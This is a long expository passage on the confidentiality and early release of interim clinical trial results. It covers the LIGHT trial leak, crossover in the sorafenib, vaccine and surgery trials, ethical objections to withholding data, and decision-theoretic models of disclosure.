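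The board had no power to publish the data or to make AstraZeneca do so. It could only write a letter, which worked because one of the recipients was a government institute willing to go public overnight. In a trial funded by a company alone, the committee's letter would go to the company. If the company ignored it, members could resign or approach the regulator or an ethics board, though a confidentiality agreement might make them hesitate. A charter can settle this beforehand by letting the committee see any press release about interim results before it goes out, and by naming an outside body the committee may contact if the sponsor refuses to correct the release.

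## Releasing some results while the trial goes on

Regulators and researchers sometimes release part of a trial's results early because some questions can be answered years before others. A cancer trial may show within a year that a drug slows tumours, but need several more years to show whether patients live longer. Patients would like the drug in the meantime. But both sets of results come from the same people, who may switch treatments or leave the trial once they hear the early results.

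### Approval at an interim safety look

BioWorld (2015) reports that the FDA began requiring large trials of heart risk for new diabetes drugs in 2008, and that its advisers voted 17 to 6 in 2012 to ask the same of obesity drugs. Counting the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in these trials can take many years. According to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015), the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Thomas Fleming had proposed a compromise. Under it, a company may sell its drug once interim results rule out a large increase in risk, and the same trial continues until it can rule out a smaller one.

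LIGHT, the trial of the obesity drug Contrave, followed this plan. It assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people at raised cardiovascular risk to Contrave or placebo. The FDA would consider approval if, after about 87 events, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio lay entirely below 2.0. After 378 events, the interval had to lie below 1.4.

We can use the standard error formula from the first section, 2/√D, to calculate how low the observed hazard ratio must be to meet each limit. With 87 events, the top of the confidence interval is 1.52 times the observed hazard ratio, so a drug passes if the observed ratio is below 1.31. With 378 events, it passes if the observed ratio is below 1.14.

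| True hazard ratio | Chance of passing at 87 events | Chance of passing at 378 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 (no effect) | 90% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 66% | 32% |
| 1.4 | 38% | 2.5% |

A drug that raises the risk by 40% has a good chance of getting through the first stage, so the trial has to continue. The table also shows why news of an approval does little damage to the trial. A drug that protects the heart passes 99% of the time and one that does nothing passes 90% of the time, so doctors who hear that a drug passed can hardly tell which kind it is. They would learn much more from the observed ratio, so it has to stay hidden. A few employees must see it to prepare the application, and a written data access plan governs their access.

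### LIGHT

Orexigen Therapeutics, a small company in San Diego, began the trial in June 2012. In November 2013 the DMC gave the company the first-quarter results, with 35 events on Contrave and 59 on placebo. The ratio was 0.59, with a confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.90, so the drug easily passed the first test.

It also appeared to cut cardiovascular risk by 41%, which nobody had expected. The result was about 2.5 standard errors from no difference. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary for four equally spaced looks would have required 4.05 standard errors at the first.

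Orexigen had agreed to limit the figures to the staff who needed them for the FDA application, but more than 100 people saw them, including the board of directors. The FDA approved Contrave on 10 September 2014, before any of the figures were public. However, it decided that LIGHT could no longer serve its main regulatory purpose, which was to test the 1.4 limit, and required a new trial. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Cardiovascular safety of naltrexone-bupropion combination remains uncertain after termination of trial* quotes the investigators' explanation that "business interests within the sponsor" knew the results.

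Most of what is known about Orexigen's next steps comes from a lawsuit by its investors. *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (Tashima, 2018), an appeals court opinion, summarises their complaint. According to the complaint, the FDA warned executives in June 2014 that the interim figures were likely to change. Less than a month later, Orexigen put the figures in a confidential patent application, and that winter it asked the patent office to publish the application.

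The results were published on 3 March 2015, and Orexigen described them in a filing to the securities regulator. Its shares, which had closed at $5.79 the day before, peaked at $9.37 and closed at $7.64, up 32%. Securities rules did not formally require the disclosure, according to Fleming, who chaired LIGHT's monitoring committee and so was a party to the dispute.

On the same day, the committee reviewed the second quarter of the data. The event ratio below is the number of events on Contrave divided by the number on placebo. This ratio is close to the hazard ratio because the groups were almost equal in size.

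| Period | Contrave | Placebo | Event ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, to 23 November 2013 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter, to 3 March 2015 | 55 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Both quarters | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| Events added by the final report | 29 | 22 | 1.32 |
| Final report | 119 | 124 | 0.96 |

If the drug's effect were constant, a gap this wide between the two quarters would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Nissen, who chaired the steering committee, said nobody could be sure whether the early result had been luck or long-term use was starting to cause harm. The publicity cannot explain the reversal, because the second quarter ended on the day the patent application came out. The trial was also double-blind, so the people at Orexigen who knew the totals had no obvious way to influence which patients had heart attacks.

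The steering committee voted unanimously to stop the trial and told Orexigen on 26 March. Contrave was already on sale, so placebo patients could leave the trial and take it. Nissen also expected doctors to be reluctant to assign anyone to placebo after reading that the drug prevented heart attacks. According to the complaint, Orexigen's executives told analysts on 8 May that the study was continuing. Four days later the companies announced that the trial was ending but left out the new figures, and the Cleveland Clinic, where Nissen worked, published them. Orexigen's shares closed at $5.02 the next day, lower than before the patent news.

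The appeals court let part of the investors' case proceed. It held that because Orexigen had promoted the early results, it had a duty to disclose that later ones undermined them (Faruqi & Faruqi, *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Cert in Orexigen Suit*, 2019). The court decided only whether the complaint was adequate, not whether its account was true. Even so, a company that publishes a favourable interim result may have much less freedom to withhold the next one.

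### Did LIGHT have to stop?

Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty argued in an editorial that LIGHT could have continued if its leaders had published the second-quarter data to correct the false impression. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016) reports their view and Nissen's reply that the committee had no choice. The editorial's suggestion seems reasonable for doctors and patients, since an overall ratio of 0.88 with a wide interval gives little reason to switch. But the FDA had already ruled out using the trial for its main purpose, so continuing would have meant paying for several more years of a study that the regulator would not accept.

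LIGHT had already met its target numerically. The final hazard ratio was 0.95 on 243 events, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 0.74 to 1.22, below the limit of 1.4. But the investigators declined to claim success because the trial had ended early and outside its plan. LIGHT lost credibility because of the breach, although there is no evidence that the breach changed the figures.

Even if LIGHT had been completed, it would have had a weakness unrelated to the leak, because only 37.5% of the Contrave group were still taking the drug after a year. Suppose Contrave raised risk by 40%, but only while people took it, and they took it for 37.5% of the follow-up. The measured increase would be 15%, and the drug would pass the final test about 48% of the time, instead of 2.5% if everyone had kept taking it. The trial could therefore have shown that prescribing Contrave was fairly safe without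 showing that it was safe for people who keep taking it.

### What became of the replacement

The new trial, CONVENE, was supposed to enrol about 8,800 people at an estimated cost of more than $200 million. It enrolled 67, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone/Bupropion Cardiovascular Outcomes Study*. Fierce Pharma's *Orexigen puts Contrave at risk by stopping yet another heart study* reports that Takeda, Orexigen's larger partner, gave up the drug in 2016 and that Orexigen stopped CONVENE a month later, saying it would start again under its own control. Orexigen later filed for bankruptcy.

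A third trial, INFORMUS, began in January 2024 under the drug's current owner, Currax Pharmaceuticals (2024). The planned enrollment is 8,600 participants, and this time the registry entry specifies that the sponsor will be blinded. According to a copy of the entry on Syfrah, the trial had stopped recruiting by March 2026 and is due to finish collecting its main data in January 2029.

European regulators made INFORMUS a condition of the drug's licence in 2025 and expect results in 2028. EMA's *Mysimba*, named after the drug's European brand, concludes that studies have raised no cardiovascular concern for up to 12 months of use but that safety with longer use remains uncertain. By 2028, patients will have waited about 14 years since the US approval for an answer. The leak caused the loss of the first trial, but Contrave's weak sales and Takeda's departure probably caused much of the later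 delay.

Other two-stage trials went better. BioWorld reports that the FDA approved the diabetes drug alogliptin in January 2013 on interim data from a trial called EXAMINE, which finished that September with reassuring results. The interim data had to stay secret for only eight months, however, so EXAMINE was an easier test of secrecy than LIGHT. For canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, FDA advisers discussed the interim heart data at a meeting, and the manufacturer chose to start a second trial to meet the post-approval requirements.

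Sharfstein suggested that investigators should send interim safety results straight to the FDA, not to the company. The agency mainly needs to know whether the drug has passed. Without the results, the company would find it harder to answer the agency's questions or write accurate safety information for doctors. But this arrangement would have prevented the breach in LIGHT, because the company could not have put a ratio it had never seen in its patent application.

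### Approval on an early marker

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for life-threatening diseases based on a marker, such as slower tumour growth, that probably predicts a real benefit. The company must then confirm that patients live longer or feel better. In cancer, one trial often provides the evidence for both the approval and the confirmation. The sponsor releases the tumour data, and the survival data are supposed to stay with the data monitoring committee (DMC).

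Fleming and colleagues use the kidney cancer drug sorafenib to show how releasing interim results can go wrong. Interim data showed that the drug strongly delayed tumour growth, and after their release the trial let placebo patients switch to it. At the end, the death rate in the sorafenib group was 0.88 times that in the placebo group, with a p-value of 0.146. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 1.05, so sorafenib may have cut the death rate by about a quarter or not at all.

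Nearly half of the placebo patients eventually switched to the drug, according to the trial's final survival report. If half the controls had received the drug's full benefit from the start, a true ratio of 0.78 would have appeared as about 0.88, calculated by applying the dilution formula to the logarithm of the ratio. But the switchers started late, and some may have benefited little, so this calculation shows only that crossover could have hidden a worthwhile effect.

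Fleming and colleagues call the release a breach of confidentiality that harmed the science. But people with advanced kidney cancer then had few other treatments, and asking them to stay on placebo would have been hard once doctors knew that sorafenib held back the disease. A trial with crossover can still answer the practical question of whether patients live longer if they take the drug immediately rather than when their cancer grows. It can't show how much longer they live than they would without ever taking the drug. Korn, Freidlin and Abrams (2011), in *Overall Survival As the Outcome for Randomized Clinical Trials*, review how to interpret survival when effective treatments are available afterwards.

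The tumour data alone gave patients a reason to switch, so keeping the survival figures secret would not have solved this problem. It is better to enrol patients in a second trial, perhaps at another stage of disease, before approval makes the drug easy to obtain. A US law of December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. HARMONi-3 faces a milder version of the problem, since doctors now know that ivonescimab delays progression but not whether it prolongs life.

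### Short-term results from operations

In the 1990s, four groups of surgeons began trials comparing keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery with open surgery to remove part of the colon in patients with cancer. Patients were likely to recover faster after keyhole surgery, but surgeons feared it might leave cancer behind. Three of the groups, COST, CLASICC and COLOR, published short-term outcomes such as pain, hospital stay and quality of life before they knew how often the cancer returned.

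COST, which published first, found only a slight gain in quality of life, and its investigators told surgeons not to offer the keyhole operation until the cancer results were in. In later publications, CLASICC's investigators predicted that long-term outcomes would probably be similar, and COLOR's declared the operation safe. An editorial in the *Lancet* suggested that keyhole surgery might be "the new gold standard". Use of the operation outside trials then rose substantially. Fleming and colleagues take this as a sign that surgeons had made up their minds too early, though surgeons were also gaining experience with the technique and the equipment was improving. Fleming and colleagues made up the monitoring committee of ALCCaS, the fourth trial, so they had a direct interest in surgeons keeping an open mind.

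The long-term results, which appeared between 2004 and 2012, mostly supported the surgeons' guess.

| Trial | Outcome | Keyhole | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| COST | Cancer returned within 3 years | 16% | 18% |
| CLASICC | Alive after 3 years | 68% | 67% |
| COLOR | Alive and free of cancer after 3 years | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| ALCCaS | Alive after 5 years | 78% | 76% |

COLOR's investigators had decided in advance that keyhole surgery could be at most 7 percentage points worse, and the trial narrowly failed to meet that limit because the confidence interval for the difference reached 7.2. A true deficit of 7 points would have meant 700 more deaths or recurrences for every 10,000 patients, so surgeons who adopted the operation in 2005 were exposing their patients to a real risk.

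The early publications did little harm to the trials, because all three had finished enrolling by then. A patient cannot switch from open to keyhole surgery after the surgeon has removed the tumour. Doctors could still have scanned one group more often or given it more chemotherapy, but deaths are hard to misjudge, and there is no sign of distortion in the survival figures.

### Covid-19 vaccines

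The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial enrolled about 44,000 people, who were to be followed for two years. By late 2020 there had been 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, when half of the participants had been followed for at least two months after their second dose. The results showed beyond reasonable doubt that the vaccine prevented Covid-19, but not how long protection would last.

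The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's. Both companies then offered vaccination to their placebo groups, and most people accepted. Some scientists argued that it was fair to keep volunteers on placebo until their turn came in the public programme, since a healthy 30-year-old outside the trial could not yet get a dose either. That argument was sound for only a few months, and it did not apply to older volunteers and health workers, who could already get the vaccine elsewhere.

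The placebo group had been most useful for measuring how protection changed over time. Before it disappeared, the Pfizer trial found an efficacy of 96% in the first two months, 90% in the next two and 84% after that. Losing the group mattered less for detecting rare side effects, because researchers needed data from the millions vaccinated outside the trial anyway. Even if none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 6,700.

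Statisticians had proposed a way to recover some of the lost information. Everyone in the trial receives a second course of injections, in which the placebo group gets vaccine and the vaccine group gets placebo, and nobody learns the order. Researchers then compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. If the early group has r times the infection rate of the late group, then

efficacy in the early group = 1 − r × (1 − efficacy in the late group).

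If the early group's case rate is three times the late group's (r = 3) and the late group's efficacy is 95%, the early group's efficacy is 85%. Novavax used such a blinded crossover, but Pfizer and Moderna told participants what they had received. Moderna's investigators could still compare the two groups. In July and August 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading, they found 77.1 cases per 1,000 person-years among people vaccinated early and 49.0 among those vaccinated about five months later, so r was 1.57. This showed that protection was fading, but without a placebo group the trial could not show how much remained. If the late group's efficacy was 90%, the early group's was 84%, but if the late group's was 80%, the early group's was 69%.

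### Platform trials and shared controls

A platform trial cannot publish a finished comparison in full without also publishing results for its control group, which may still be needed for comparison with other treatments. In June 2020, RECOVERY, a British trial in hospital patients with Covid-19, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not prevent deaths and, within two weeks, that the steroid dexamethasone did. Both announcements included death rates under usual care. The trial continued testing azithromycin, an antibiotic that shared many of those control patients, until November.

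Outsiders can combine published control results with pooled counts, as an earlier section explained. They can also learn something from the control group's luck. If the controls happen to do badly, every treatment compared with them looks better. With one control group of the same size as each treatment group, the chance errors in two comparisons have a correlation of

(1/n) / (1/n + 1/n) = ½.

Suppose neither of two treatments works, but the first appears to beat their shared control group by 2.4 standard errors. If all three groups are the same size, the second treatment will be ahead by 1.2 standard errors on average. A larger control group weakens this correlation between the two results. RECOVERY put twice as many patients in its control group as in each treatment group, which lowers the correlation from one half to one third and the second treatment's expected lead to 0.8. If the first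 treatment does work, only the part of its lead due to chance raises the second's expected lead, and outsiders do not know how large that part is.

The dexamethasone result affected the rest of RECOVERY mainly by changing ordinary care. When the trial reported on another drug, tocilizumab, in 2021, 82% of the patients in that comparison were taking steroids. The comparison remained fair because both groups had joined over the same period, but the result now showed the effect of adding tocilizumab to steroids, which was what doctors needed to know by then. Withholding a result that could save lives to keep the control group unchanged would have been indefensible.

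### The proposal of Korn and colleagues

Monitoring committees ordinarily recommend early release only when a result crosses a stopping boundary. *Stopping or Reporting Early for Positive Results in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, 2009) reviews this practice in US cancer trials. The rule can work badly for non-inferiority trials. The new treatment in these trials is often gentler or shorter than the old one, and researchers hope to find that survival is about equal. That result would never cross a boundary for superiority, so patients may have to wait years for the results while the trial collects enough deaths.

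In 2005 Edward Korn, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, and colleagues proposed that such trials release their data once all patients have enrolled and finished treatment. Most of the behaviour that causes operational bias is impossible by then, because it is too late for anyone to refuse to enrol or to stop the assigned treatment early. People outside the trial could weigh the early survival figures against the new treatment's known advantages.

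Fleming and colleagues accept this, but warn that the news can still affect later care, follow-up and how outcomes are judged. They also dispute Korn's claim that the early data would be a good guide to practice, citing the trial of ddI and ddC from the first section, in which the early results were misleading.

The example supports only part of their reply. Patients in that trial took their drugs for months or years, so under Korn's rule the committee could not have released the data at the early looks. But the example shows how unreliable small numbers are, and this problem remains after treatment has ended. A trial that must rule out a 30% increase in deaths with 90% power needs about 610 deaths. After a third of those deaths, an equally good treatment has a 16% chance of looking at least 15% worse, compared with 4% at the end. Korn's proposal therefore removes much of the danger to the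 trial, but not the danger to patients whose doctors act on early figures. Requiring a minimum number of events before release would reduce that danger but delay the results.

### When partial release did least harm

The timing of treatment seems to have mattered most. The colectomy trials could publish early with little damage because all the operations had been done. In the sorafenib trial, patients were still on placebo, could get the drug and had a strong reason to want it. The ganciclovir and betaseron trials show that placebo patients will sometimes stay in a trial after good news about the drug, but neither trial had published encouraging data of its own.

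Partial release was also safer when the published part answered a question conclusively. The vaccine trials lost their placebo groups, but their efficacy estimates were too strong for later events to overturn. The first quarter of LIGHT's data ruled out a doubling of risk, and publishing that conclusion did no visible harm. The problem was the ratio of 0.59, which was far too uncertain to support a claim of benefit.

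A short wait for the hidden results also helps, because people have less time to leak them or act on a guess. RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days, and EXAMINE finished eight months after approval, whereas LIGHT had three quarters of its events still to come. These are only a few trials, and they differ in many other ways. But they suggest that a sponsor planning a partial release should first check whether control patients can still get the treatment and, if so, enrol a separate group of patients for the long-term question.

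## The case for publishing interim results, and the replies

Keeping interim results confidential helps keep a trial's findings reliable, which mostly benefits future patients. But it disadvantages people deciding today whether to join, and those already taking the treatment that seems to be doing worse. Some researchers think it is wrong to withhold the results from them, even if doing so makes trials more reliable.

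### The objection

Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2001), in *Monitoring clinical trials*, argued that interim data should be public. They accept that monitoring committees do useful work, such as stopping a trial of folic acid early once the vitamin had clearly prevented neural tube defects in babies. They object to withholding data before the evidence is that strong. Suppose a woman with cancer asks which of two treatments is better. Nobody knows for certain, but a committee has relevant figures and withholds them, partly because she might refuse to join the trial if she saw them. Keeping her ignorant secures her help for the benefit of future patients, which Lilford and colleagues argue breaks Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means to other people's ends.

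Kant's rule allows people to make sacrifices for others if they understand and accept them, which makes informed consent important. A consent form usually explains that doctors don't know which treatment is better, but after an interim look the committee may have a fairly good idea. With five looks and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, a trial stops at the third look only if z exceeds 2.634. If z is 2.6, the trial may continue, although someone who started with a flat prior, under which every size of benefit or harm is equally likely, would put the probability that the new treatment is better at Φ(z), or 99.5%. The next patient would then have an even chance of getting the treatment that is almost certainly worse.

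Patients and doctors often act on much weaker evidence than this, and a patient with a year to live cannot wait for a result that would satisfy a regulator. Lilford, Edwards and Braunholtz (1999) add that knowledge comes in degrees, so ignorance does not end at a boundary. They conclude that withholding the data is unethical whatever its effect on recruitment. The 2001 article also argues that withholding is inconsistent, because if a separate small trial had finished with the same figures, its researchers would have published them and later patients could have taken them into account.

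Some investigators have acted on this argument. Investigators in COST, the trial of keyhole surgery for colon cancer, published its quality-of-life results early. Fleming and colleagues quote the explanation that the investigators and monitoring committee felt an ethical obligation to inform patients who were considering enrolling.

### Whether unreliable figures inform anyone

Fleming and colleagues reply that early figures are too unreliable to help patients choose. Their best example is the trial of the HIV drugs ddI and ddC, in which ddC's large early disadvantage later disappeared. At the first interim analysis, a reader with a flat prior would have been 99.7% sure that ddC was worse. A more sceptical reader, who expected 95% of such comparisons to give a hazard ratio between about 0.68 and 1.48, would still have been 95% sure.

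However, Fleming and colleagues chose this example because the reversal was so striking. A well-calibrated person who is 95% sure is wrong one time in 20, and would still get the better treatment far more often than by tossing a coin. A wide confidence interval is a reason to explain the uncertainty to patients, but it doesn't justify withholding the results.

The reply has more force if people misread uncertain figures. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, mention a court order that made the Israeli government publish public hospitals' results for liver transplants in children. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly preferred to go abroad, and the operation virtually stopped in Israel. Some of these parents may have chosen sensibly, but together they also cut off the further results that could have shown whether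 the hospitals were really worse.

### Consent to the secrecy itself

Another reply is that participants also want a reliable answer. Ventz and colleagues note that people commonly say they join trials in the hope of helping others and getting a better treatment. Before any data exist, joining serves both aims. Once the results favour one treatment, a patient who mainly wants the better treatment would do better to choose it outside the trial, if it is available there. The shared interest in a reliable answer therefore justifies asking patients to make a sacrifice, but it does not justify assuming that they have agreed to it.

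Investigators can ask participants directly whether they accept confidentiality. If the consent form says that a committee will see interim results and keep them confidential, nobody is deceived, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can refuse to join. Defenders of confidentiality add that participants are no worse off than patients in ordinary care, whose doctors don't have the figures either.

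This answer is better than the claim that the data are useless, but it has gaps. The comparison with ordinary care fails when the new treatment is doing harm, because a patient outside the trial would not have received it. Borg Debono and colleagues describe cases where it may be ethically imperative to tell participants about a severe safety risk and let them decide whether to stay. Refusing to take part is also a poor option for a patient who can get the new drug only in the trial.

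Consent is also incomplete if patients don't know how much the committee might withhold. "Interim results will remain confidential" sounds milder than "the committee may become 99% sure that one treatment is better and still not tell you". A consent form could state the stopping boundary in roughly the second way. Some people would then decline, which would at least show that the shorter wording was not enough for their informed consent.

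### Free evidence and Good's theorem

A result from decision theory seems to favour publication. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for that person. Let a* be the action the reasoner would choose without the evidence X. For every possible value of X, the best action given X is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available. Averaging over all the values gives

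E[max over a of E(U(a) | X)] ≥ E[U(a*)].

In other words, a reasoner who learns something useless can ignore it, and one who learns something useful can do better.

Suppose one of two treatments cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, and nobody knows which is better. An early sign points to the better treatment 70% of the time. A patient who picks at random has a 55% chance of being cured, and one who follows the sign has a 57% chance.

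Suppose 10,000 people will get the disease. If they all see the early sign and choose the treatment it favours, nobody takes the other one and the comparison ends. If 400 of them first enter a randomised trial, with 200 on each treatment, the better treatment will come out ahead about 98% of the time, and the other 9,600 can take the treatment that did better.

| Expected recoveries | Everyone follows the early sign | 400 people join a trial first |
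|---|---|---|
| Among those 400 | 228 | 220 |
| Among the other 9,600 | 5,472 | 5,741 |

The trial leads to 8 fewer recoveries among its participants and about 270 more among other people. Each of the 400 would still do better by following the sign, so if they all care only about their own recovery, publishing the sign leaves the group worse off.

Good's theorem assumes that one person makes the decision and cares about all its consequences. It also assumes that using evidence today doesn't reduce what people can learn tomorrow. Neither assumption holds for patients in a trial, because the evidence comes from their own choices and mostly benefits others. A single planner who cared equally about all 10,000 people would run the trial despite seeing the early sign, so seeing it would do no harm. The theorem also assumes that the reasoner interprets evidence correctly, but some patients and journalists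 misinterpret it.

Secrecy produces a net gain in recoveries only if enough outsiders benefit. The trial improves each outsider's chance of recovery by 2.8 percentage points, so it needs about 290 outsiders to make up for 8 lost recoveries, and a very rare disease may not have that many. Even with 9,600 outsiders, the calculation adds up gains and losses across different people, and Lilford and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to weigh the interests of present patients against those of later ones.

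### When would patients stop joining?

Publication does this damage only if it stops people from enrolling. Suppose patients agree to randomisation only while the probability that the new treatment is better lies between 20% and 80%. With a flat prior, that probability is Φ(z), so recruitment ends when z is above 0.84 or below −0.84. If the treatments are equally good, a single published look has a 40% chance of ending recruitment. A second look, after twice as much data, raises the total chance to 57%.

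Publication could stop a trial of an effective treatment even sooner. If a trial with 90% power publishes interim results after a quarter of the data, recruitment ends 79% of the time, nearly always because the new treatment looks good. The evidence may be no stronger than a one-sided p-value of 0.2, which is far too weak for a regulator. Patients would then refuse randomisation because they wanted the new drug, and the unfinished trial could not support its approval.

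Lilford and colleagues answer that patients value outcomes differently and their doctors hold different opinions, so news that makes some patients unwilling to join will make others willing. Suppose a third of the eligible patients in the example would join if the probability that the new treatment is better were between 20% and 80%. Another third distrust the new treatment and would join only if that probability were between 60% and 95%. The remaining third already want it and would accept randomisation only if the probability were between 5% and 40%. At the start, with the probability at 50%, only the first third join. After one interim look, if the two treatments are equally effective, there is a 40% chance that the number of willing patients doubles, a 50% chance that it stays the same and only a 10% chance that nobody is willing.

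This version requires that many patients refused at the start, which is common. The trial also enrols different kinds of people before and after each release, which makes the final result harder to apply. Real patients in the ganciclovir and betaseron trials stayed after hearing strong results from other studies, so the assumed range of 20% to 80% is probably too narrow for some of them. QUARTZ recruited faster after it released its figures. The example therefore shows how publication could end a trial, but the probability of 0.40 comes entirely from the assumed range.

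### An adviser who reveals less

Kremer, Mansour and Perry show how withholding information can help a group without forcing anyone to act against their own interests. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, such as two driving routes. Each option has a fixed payoff that nobody knows until someone tries it. An adviser sees every earlier payoff and decides what to tell the next person.

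In their worked example, the first option gives a reward between −1 and 5, with an average of 2. The second gives a reward between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. All values in each range are equally likely, so the first user takes the first option. If the adviser publishes the reward from that choice, the second user tries the other option only when the reward was below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries the second option, although it might be better.

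Suppose the adviser instead gives only a recommendation, and recommends the second option whenever the first option's payoff was 1 or less. A user who is told to take the second option can work out that the first option's payoff is between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second option's average payoff is also 0, so the user has no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that somebody tests the second option, to one in three.

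The adviser can extend testing with the third user. A recommendation of the second option could now mean either that the second user tried it and found it better or that nobody has tried it yet. The chance of benefiting from an earlier test makes up for the risk of being the one who tests. Kremer and colleagues calculate that the adviser can now include cases where the first option paid up to 3.23, and that the fourth user can cover the rest. Their calculation appears to leave out the cases in which the second user tried the second option and found it worse. Including them lowers the limit to about 2.46, and the whole range is not covered until the sixth user. The average payoffs to later users show that this does not change their conclusion.

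| What the adviser reveals | Average payoff to later users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 |
| Every earlier payoff | 2.25 |
| Only a recommendation | 2.60 |

Part of this gain comes from making the second user worse off, who gets 2.00 on average under the recommendation policy but would get 2.08 if the adviser published everything. The number of users who have to test the uncertain option stays small however many users there are. Kremer and colleagues give a real example, the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

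A monitoring committee that says only "continue" resembles this adviser. Suppose a trial compares two treatments that looked equally good at the start, and its stopping boundary is the same in both directions. A patient who knows only that the trial is still running has no reason to prefer either treatment, so the patient can expect to do as well by joining, with an even chance of each, as by choosing one. If the trial publishes its interim figures, the patient may have a reason to prefer one treatment, and would then expect to do worse by joining than by choosing it.

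The argument works only if patients know the committee's rule and trust the committee to follow it. In the model, an adviser serving many users wants the second option tested in nearly every case. If the second user suspects that the adviser recommends that option regardless of the first option's reward, the user will ignore the advice, because following it would mean doing 2 points worse on average. Kremer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the adviser commits to a policy in advance and that users know the policy. A published stopping boundary is close to such a commitment, although a committee can depart from it. Patients cannot check an adaptation rule in a confidential appendix, so agreeing to one does not meet the condition. A sponsor also weakens trust if it describes each "continue" recommendation as good news.

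In the model, the adviser can achieve the best possible result for the group when users know nothing about their place in the queue, because each user then wants whatever is best for the average user. Members of the public asked how trials should work in general are roughly in this position, but a newly diagnosed patient is not. Public support for confidentiality therefore cannot replace that patient's consent.

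### Delayed or scheduled release

A trial can compromise between permanent secrecy and immediate publication by waiting until its estimates are reasonably precise. Ventz and colleagues suggest releasing them once the confidence interval narrows to a length fixed in advance. This avoids publishing the most erratic early figures, but the release may come too late for the people it is meant to inform. Their simulated brain cancer trials ended after 144 deaths. If the limits of the interval had to be within a factor of 1.5 of the estimated hazard ratio, the release would come after about 94 deaths. With steady recruitment over 28 months and a median survival of 10 months, about 186 of the 224 patients would have joined by then. The release would mostly inform people already in the trial, who could use it to decide whether to leave.

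Delaying release works better when treatment is short. Ventz and colleagues give the example of a blinded intensive-care trial of a way to prevent infections, where treatment lasts a few hours and results arrive within days. A release can then come between one batch of patients and the next, when nobody is in the middle of treatment and able to react to it.

Investigators can also commit to fixed release dates before anyone has seen the data. Stephens and colleagues report that GRIT, a trial about when to deliver babies who were growing poorly in the womb, had regular releases planned from the outset. A fixed schedule prevents a sponsor from publishing only when the figures look good. Releases need not be frequent to affect recruitment. In simulations by Ventz and colleagues, the first trial of an effective drug finished recruiting only about four months later with yearly releases than with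 monthly ones, and much sooner than with none. But recruitment also responded strongly when investigators exaggerated the benefit of a useless drug, so someone other than the sponsor would have to check the figures.

*Dissemination of decisions on interim analyses needs wider debate* (Bird, 2001), a letter replying to Lilford and colleagues, proposed changing the randomisation as well, so that patients who had seen the interim data could choose a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of getting a particular treatment. In the earlier example, where the sign is right 70% of the time, an even split gives participants the better treatment half the time. With a 70% chance of the treatment that the sign favours, they get the better one 58% of the time, and the loss among 400 participants falls from 8 recoveries to about 5. However, a 70:30 split needs about 19% more patients than an even split for the same precision,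 and researchers must compare treatments separately within each group of patients who chose the same odds. Bird added that patients' choices would show how they understood the data. As far as Bird knew, no trial had used the method since it was proposed in 1994.

### Release on request

Another possibility is to give interim results only to people who ask for them. This would respect patients who want the figures without pressing them on those who don't. In practice it would differ little from publication, because one patient could post the figures online.

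Requests between monitoring committees are easier to keep confidential. In *Should data and safety monitoring boards share confidential interim data?*, Dixon and Lagakos (2000) consider a trial whose results support stopping early while a similar trial is still running. The second trial's data are relevant to the decision. But if the committees consult each other, the trials' results are no longer independent, and each team loses the chance to analyse and present its own results first. Dixon and Lagakos conclude that in most cases a committee should use only information that is already public.

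In *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science* (2013), Chalmers, Altman and colleagues are more favourable to sharing and describe cases in which it helped. The committees of three similar trials in patients with cerebral infarcts (strokes caused by a blocked artery) pooled all their data and decided that recruitment to all three should stop. The committees of two trials of combination treatment for HIV exchanged key results in strict confidence after a worrying trend appeared in one trial. The combined data were reassuring, and both trials kept recruiting.

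These cases weaken the argument from independence, since two separate answers are of little use to patients if one trial continues only because its committee doesn't know what the other has found. But they are success stories, and committees that regretted sharing data may have written less about it. Sharing between committees gives the people deciding on patients' behalf more evidence, but it does not satisfy Lilford and colleagues, because patients still cannot see the figures.

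## What announced progress does to competing developers

In a clinical trial, a committee can keep the interim results confidential. Companies racing to develop the same technology have no such committee, so each decides what to announce. A rival that hears of progress may give up because it expects to lose, work harder because the news shows that the goal can be reached, or copy the method. Although a race has no single estimate to bias, announcements can change which projects companies try and how carefully they work, and published scores can stop measuring what they are meant to.

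### When a leader reveals its results

A leading firm sometimes reveals intermediate results even though they help its rival. According to Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008), the firm does this to show its commitment to the project, which may persuade the rival to quit.

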